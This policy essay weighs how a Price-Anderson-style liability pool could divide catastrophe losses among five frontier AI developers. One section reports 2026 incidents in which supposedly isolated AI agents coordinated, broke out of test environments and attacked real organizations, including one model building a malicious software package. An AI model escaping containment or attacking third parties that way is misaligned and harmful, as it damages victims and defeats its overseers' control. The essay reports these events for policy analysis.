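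### How the two industries compare

| Feature | Large US reactors | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 95 reactors | Perhaps five companies |
| Similarity | The largest produces about three times as much power as the smallest | One may have dozens of times another's revenue |
| Ability to pay | Most owners can afford the yearly charge | Ranges from some of the world's richest companies to startups that lose money |
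| Common causes of failure | Some share a design, but an accident usually starts at one site | Copies of one model run for thousands of customers at once |
| Rivalry | Owners gain little from another plant's troubles | Companies compete for the same customers and staff |
| Public oversight | The NRC licenses every reactor, inspects it and can close it | US developers need no license to train or release a model |

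The count of five comes from AI Frontiers, whose proposal for catastrophe bonds lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as major labs that might take part. To estimate the size of the market, it assumes that each would pay about $10 million a year. These payments would support only $350 million to $500 million of cover, which is partly why all five could afford to pay the same amount.

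Trout asked which developers, given their finances in mid-2025, could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought many of the startups could not, and he was unsure whether OpenAI and Anthropic could raise the money from investors.

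Those figures went out of date quickly. Trout put Anthropic's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) at about $2 billion. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing an unnamed source, that it had passed $65 billion. Unlike a reactor's capacity, which barely changes in decades, a developer's ability to pay can change more than thirtyfold in little over a year.

Collecting from a developer that refused or failed to pay would also be harder. The government can claim a reactor owner's property and suspend its operating license. A claim on an AI startup's property might be worth little once its staff had left. Trout points out that a startup's main assets are often its algorithms and its staff, who can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete agreements.

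A disaster could also weaken every member financially just when the pool needed their money. According to AI Frontiers, a serious AI catastrophe would probably cause AI companies' share prices to fall sharply. Reactor owners face a similar danger. Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years after the Fukushima accident. But many American reactor owners also have other power plants or electricity networks, while some AI startups have no business besides AI.

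### Dividing a $10 billion loss

Suppose five developers together have to pay $10 billion for a disaster. Their yearly revenues are $70 billion, $65 billion, $20 billion, $10 billion and $1 billion. The two largest are close to figures the press reported for OpenAI and Anthropic in August and September 2026, and the others are illustrative.

The table shows three ways to divide the bill, with each payment given as a percentage of the company's yearly revenue. The risk-rated shares are based on the assumption that a developer's expected harm grows with its revenue and also depends on its safeguards. Per dollar of revenue, Firm A's expected harm is half that of Firms B and C, Firm D's is twice theirs, and Firm E's is ten times theirs.

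| Firm and yearly revenue | Equal share | Share by revenue | Risk-rated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, $70 billion | $2.00 billion (3%) | $4.22 billion (6%) | $2.33 billion (3%) |
| B, $65 billion | $2.00 billion (3%) | $3.92 billion (6%) | $4.33 billion (7%) |
| C, $20 billion | $2.00 billion (10%) | $1.20 billion (6%) | $1.33 billion (7%) |
| D, $10 billion | $2.00 billion (20%) | $0.60 billion (6%) | $1.33 billion (13%) |
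| E, $1 billion | $2.00 billion (200%) | $0.06 billion (6%) | $0.67 billion (67%) |

If the pool let members spread their payments over time, as Price-Anderson does, and capped each company's annual payment at 10 percent of its revenue, Firm E would need 20 years to pay an equal share and seven years to pay a risk-rated share. Charging for risk could therefore also bankrupt a small developer. Under revenue-based shares, all five companies could pay within a year.

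Equal shares would also limit how much the pool could raise. If no member could be charged more than 10 percent of its revenue, the equal charge could be at most $100 million each, or $500 million a year in total. Revenue-based shares with the same limit would raise $16.6 billion. Without Firm E, the smallest company, the other four could each afford $1 billion, so admitting it would cut the yearly total from $4 billion to $500 million.

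The Price-Anderson pool has a milder version of this problem, because its annual charge has to suit small owners as well as large ones. But the pool charges by the reactor, so an owner's bill grows with the size of its business, whereas equal shares for each AI company would ignore differences in size.

Revenue is an imperfect guide to what a company can afford. Trout cites a report that OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, so paying even 6 percent of revenue would have added to a heavy loss. By contrast, xAI had annualized revenue of only $100 million in December 2024, but it soon reached a valuation of $80 billion and had the backing of the world's richest man. A formula could combine revenue with assets, though owners might then dispute the value of their technology.

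### What changes with only five members

If one of five equal members failed to pay, the pool would lose 20 percent of its money, compared with about 1 percent for the Price-Anderson pool if the owner of one reactor failed to pay. With revenue-based shares, the AI pool would lose only 0.6 percent if Firm E failed to pay, but 42 percent if Firm A did. Revenue-based shares may still be the better risk, because a large company is less likely to run out of money, unless it caused the disaster and faces other costs as well.

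Lawmakers could require the remaining members to cover the missing payments. If Firm E could pay nothing, each of the other four would owe $2.5 billion under equal shares, which is a quarter of Firm D's yearly revenue. If Firm D then failed too, the remaining three would owe $3.3 billion each. Price-Anderson does not make owners cover one another's defaults, but an AI pool would have so few members that defaults might leave victims badly short without such a rule.

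An equal-share pool gives its members a stronger incentive to take care when it is small, because each of n members keeps 1/n of any saving. Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point, saving the pool an average of $100 million a year. A developer in a pool of five would keep $20 million of that, while the owner of a single reactor in a pool of 95 would keep about $1 million.

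A developer would gain the same $20 million if a rival took the precaution. The four rivals together would gain $80 million, so they would have good reason to share the cost of inspecting the fifth. If shares were based on revenue, Firm A's stake would rise to $42 million, but Firm E's would fall to only $600,000. A small developer could then afford its share of the bill, but it would lose nearly all of the incentive the pool gives it to be careful.

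Rivalry could weaken the developers' incentive to watch one another. If a disaster drove customers away from Firm B and Firm A gained 5 percent of Firm B's sales, Firm A's revenue would rise by $3.25 billion a year, while its equal share of the loss would be $2 billion. Only part of the new revenue would be profit, however, and frightened customers might stop using AI altogether. A reactor owner has much less to gain from a meltdown at someone else's plant.

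Trout thinks the race for market share distorts developers' decisions more than their inability to pay for a disaster does. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If that guess is right, how the pool's bill is divided would have little effect on their behavior.

He also doubts that a charge collected only after a disaster would be enough to make developers cooperate, since the retrospective premium did not lead reactor owners to police themselves before Three Mile Island. That precedent is discouraging but not decisive, because each member of an AI pool would have a much larger stake than reactor owners had then.

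### The incidents of 2026

Several AI models broke into real organizations in 2026 while developers were testing their hacking skills. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during one such test. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

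On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organizations during tests that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The developers had set up some of the tests incorrectly, and one contractor reportedly ran some of the tests in which more than one company's models escaped.

A common cause of failure, such as a mistake by a shared contractor, could undermine a small pool. If the mistake let two developers' models cause major damage at the same time, both developers might be unable to pay, in which case an equal-share pool of five would lose 40 percent of its money. No one could tell from a developer's revenue or computing power that it depended on the same contractor as its rivals.

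The incidents also differed in ways that an equal charge would not reflect. OpenAI's involved hundreds of agents working together against one company, while Anthropic's involved separate tests and several victims. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training. These differences might justify charging the companies different amounts, but they don't clearly show which should pay more.

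Charging developers more for each incident they disclose would give them a reason to investigate less or to describe an attack as a minor testing error. A developer that has reported no incidents may be careful or lucky, or it may have had incidents and not reported them. Such a pool would have to penalize concealment much more heavily than honest reporting.

### What to charge for

Price-Anderson charges operators for each reactor, which is a licensed machine at a known place with a published capacity. AI has no obvious equivalent unit. A pool could charge by company, model, computing power or use, and each choice would encourage developers to reduce their premiums in a different way.

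Charging each company equally would reward mergers, even if they made no one safer. If two of the five developers merged, the four remaining companies would each owe $2.5 billion of a $10 billion loss. The merged company would owe $1.5 billion less than the two developers would have owed separately, and the other three would each owe $500 million more.

A charge for each model would depend on what counts as a separate model. Suppose Firm A offered six models and each of the other four companies offered one. Firm A would owe $6 billion and the others $1 billion each. If Firm A combined its six models into one product with six settings, each company would owe $2 billion, though the same systems would still be running. A charge on released models would also miss systems that a company uses only internally, such as one of the three systems involved in Anthropic's breaches.

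Computing power is easier to measure, because developers buy chips or rent them from cloud companies that keep records. Lawmakers already use it to decide which models need closer attention and which developers have duties under the law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's main AI safety law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Neither threshold measures how likely a model is to cause harm.

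Use may be the best measure of the chance of an accident, since a model that handles more tasks has more opportunities to do damage. But a developer cannot easily count the use of a model that other people download and run themselves. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a model released by Meta. If the chatbot harms patients, it is legally unsettled whether Meta is also responsible. An American pool might have to charge Meta for use that Meta neither sees nor earns money from.

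AI revenue would probably be the most practical basis for charges in a first version of the pool, because companies already keep audited accounts and the charge would rise roughly with their ability to pay. The pool would still need detailed rules for counting that revenue, because a company such as Google could build AI into a search engine or an office program without charging for it separately, then claim that little of its revenue came from AI.

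#### New and smaller developers

An equal charge would make it harder to start a frontier AI company. A new developer with $1 billion in revenue could owe $2 billion for a single disaster caused by another company. Investors might demand a larger stake or refuse to fund the new developer, even if its safeguards were better than its rivals'. The two largest developers might support equal shares partly because they would pay less than under a revenue formula and face fewer competitors.

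Requiring equal amounts of insurance would have a similar effect. At the prices insurers suggested to Trout, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That is 12 to 20 percent of Firm E's revenue but less than 0.3 percent of Firm A's.

Lawmakers could exempt small companies, but revenue may be a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. California's law reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. By mid-2025 xAI was operating a supercomputer with about 200,000 advanced chips, but its annualized revenue a few months earlier had been $100 million. An exemption based on revenue alone could excuse a developer that was training some of the most capable models.

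### Whether rivals could inspect one another

An AI developer would be much more reluctant than INPO's members to let a rival's engineers examine its work. The visitors might learn something that could save their own company years of research. They could also take what they learned to another competitor if they changed jobs.

Outsiders currently have little information to use instead. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) finds that many AI labs reveal too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for others to verify their claims. A pool could hire independent inspectors, give them access to confidential records and let them share only their grades and urgent warnings with the other members.

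Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers have a conflict of interest when they pick the organizations that certify their safety. He would require liability insurance so that the insurers judging a developer had their own money at stake. An industry mutual would partly address this conflict, because a lenient inspection could cost every member money. But the developers would also run the mutual, and three of five members could agree to be lenient with one another.

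Three members could also use safety rules to hold back the other two. American courts judge many agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Friedman thinks that genuine agreements on safety practices and outside audits would probably pass this test even without the antitrust exemption he proposes. Such an exemption could safely cover inspections and warnings about dangerous defects. Letting the developers agree on release dates would be riskier, because a delay that protected the public might also protect the market leader.

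Trout thinks compulsory membership in a government-approved mutual could shield safety cooperation from antitrust claims. He also thinks the industry's existing efforts to cooperate on safety are still far from resembling INPO. Five companies can arrange inspections more easily than dozens of utilities could, but each has more to lose by revealing its secrets.

### What public oversight provides

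The flat charge on reactors does little harm partly because the NRC licenses and inspects every plant. AI developers in the United States have no comparable regulator. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, calls the rules for developing and releasing foundation models (general-purpose models that other AI products run on) "anemic ex ante regulation", meaning weak rules that apply before harm occurs.

California has gone further than most states with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to report on their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that the act caps the penalty at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Firm A in the example would earn $1 million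 in about eight minutes. Victims could still sue for damages under other laws.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, and developers must begin registering with the state in November 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to test those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate a model, fine its developer and, in serious cases, restrict its sale.

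In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including all five labs on AI Frontiers' list, also signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a court could not enforce it, but it suggests that the largest developers are willing to let outsiders review at least some of their work.

None of these measures requires a developer to prove that its model is safe enough before training or releasing it, as a reactor's owner must before operating the reactor. None places government inspectors at every company, as the NRC does at every nuclear plant. The European rules come closest to the NRC's power to close a reactor, but they apply to sales in Europe and might not stop a company from training or using a dangerous model elsewhere.

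Because AI developers are not licensed, the division of losses matters more for AI than for nuclear power. The NRC can close a neglected reactor, but the threat of a larger payment may be one of the few pressures on an AI developer to maintain its safeguards. The lack of a license also removes one argument for equal shares, because the members of an AI pool would not all have met the same legal standard.

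### The best case for equality

The strongest reason to charge developers equally is that nobody may be able to tell which of them is more dangerous. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that insurers are unlikely to price AI coverage in a way that rewards safety, based on the history of cyber insurance. In the early 2010s, officials hoped that cyber insurers would learn which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them. Instead, most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry.

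Cyber insurers lacked reliable data because many companies did not report attacks. Past attacks were also a poor guide to future ones, since hackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

Insurers also relied on questionnaires that could miss serious weaknesses. A company might truthfully say that it required a second form of identification at login but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. More thorough checks cost money and annoyed customers, who could move to a less demanding insurer. After an attack, lawyers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, because victims might use that information in court.

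Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still. Experts disagree about which safeguards work, and the technology changes quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate it would grow eightfold in a year, so a safety rating the pool set in January might be out of date by December.

An equal charge would avoid these problems because developers could not lower it by hiding incidents, relabeling computing power or moving revenue to another product. It would also reflect the possibility that a small company's model is as dangerous as a large one's. If all five developers had models that could help someone design a biological weapon, one malicious user might be enough to cause a disaster, and Firm A's much larger customer base might add less risk than its revenue suggests.

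Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require audits, tests and reports of AI harms rather than wait for insurers to make companies safer. They do not recommend equal shares. When the insurers they describe couldn't measure a customer's safety, they charged by the customer's size and industry, which kept most of the insurers solvent. That is better evidence for revenue-based shares than for equal ones.

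A mutual with five members might also judge safety better than cyber insurers have. It would have no competitor offering easier inspections, and it could afford to spend millions of dollars examining each developer. According to CSIS, the most basic obstacle to covering AI is that insurers cannot see how customers use and control it. The mutual's members would understand the technology and could make access a condition of coverage, although they might still disagree about which safeguards mattered most.

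Other writers are more optimistic about insurers in general. Sharkey and Abraham predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did, and they note that the American cyber market is now worth $16.5 billion. An employee of AIUC, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, describes several startups competing to help insurers price AI risk. A growing market shows that insurers can make money from such coverage, but Schwarcz and Wolff complain that insurers can do so without making customers safer.

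AI Frontiers suggests an index that would combine independent tests of each developer's models and safeguards. Every developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that rose as its score got worse. Because the testing methods are still immature, the pool could start with a small surcharge and increase it if the scores proved reliable. That would be easier to defend than a precise risk rating or premiums that never took safety into account.

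### A larger first loss for the company at fault

Lawmakers could charge the company at fault first, which would make shares affordable and still give developers a strong reason to be careful. Suppose that company had to pay up to 20 percent of its yearly revenue before the pool paid anything, and all five companies then divided the rest by revenue. The table shows who would pay for a $10 billion disaster.

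| Company at fault | What it would pay | What the other four would pay |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10.00 billion | nothing |
| B | $10.00 billion | nothing |
| C | $4.72 billion | $5.28 billion |
| D | $2.48 billion | $7.52 billion |
| E | $0.26 billion | $9.74 billion |

The largest developers would bear the whole cost of their own disasters up to this size, so the pool would not weaken their incentives. Firm D would pay about four times as much as under revenue-based shares alone. No one would have to rate the companies in advance, though courts would have to decide who was at fault. The pool could pay victims before that dispute was settled.

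Firm E would still pay less than 3 percent of the cost of its own disaster. A higher first loss would not help much, because a company with $1 billion in revenue may not be able to pay much more. The pool would therefore need minimum safety conditions for any developer, however small, that wanted to release a frontier model. These could include independent tests for dangerous capabilities, protection against theft of the model, and secure test environments.

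Friedman suggests a related arrangement in which a mutual would offer basic coverage to developers that met minimum standards and more coverage to those that exceeded them. This would keep out a reckless developer only if the law made basic coverage compulsory, because the developer could otherwise operate without it.

The larger developers would have good reason to want strict conditions, because Firm A would owe $4.1 billion if Firm E caused the $10 billion disaster. But Firm A would also benefit if the conditions were too expensive for new competitors to meet. A public regulator would therefore be a better choice than the pool's members to set the conditions. It could let a small developer qualify by proving that its model was safe, without requiring it to be rich.
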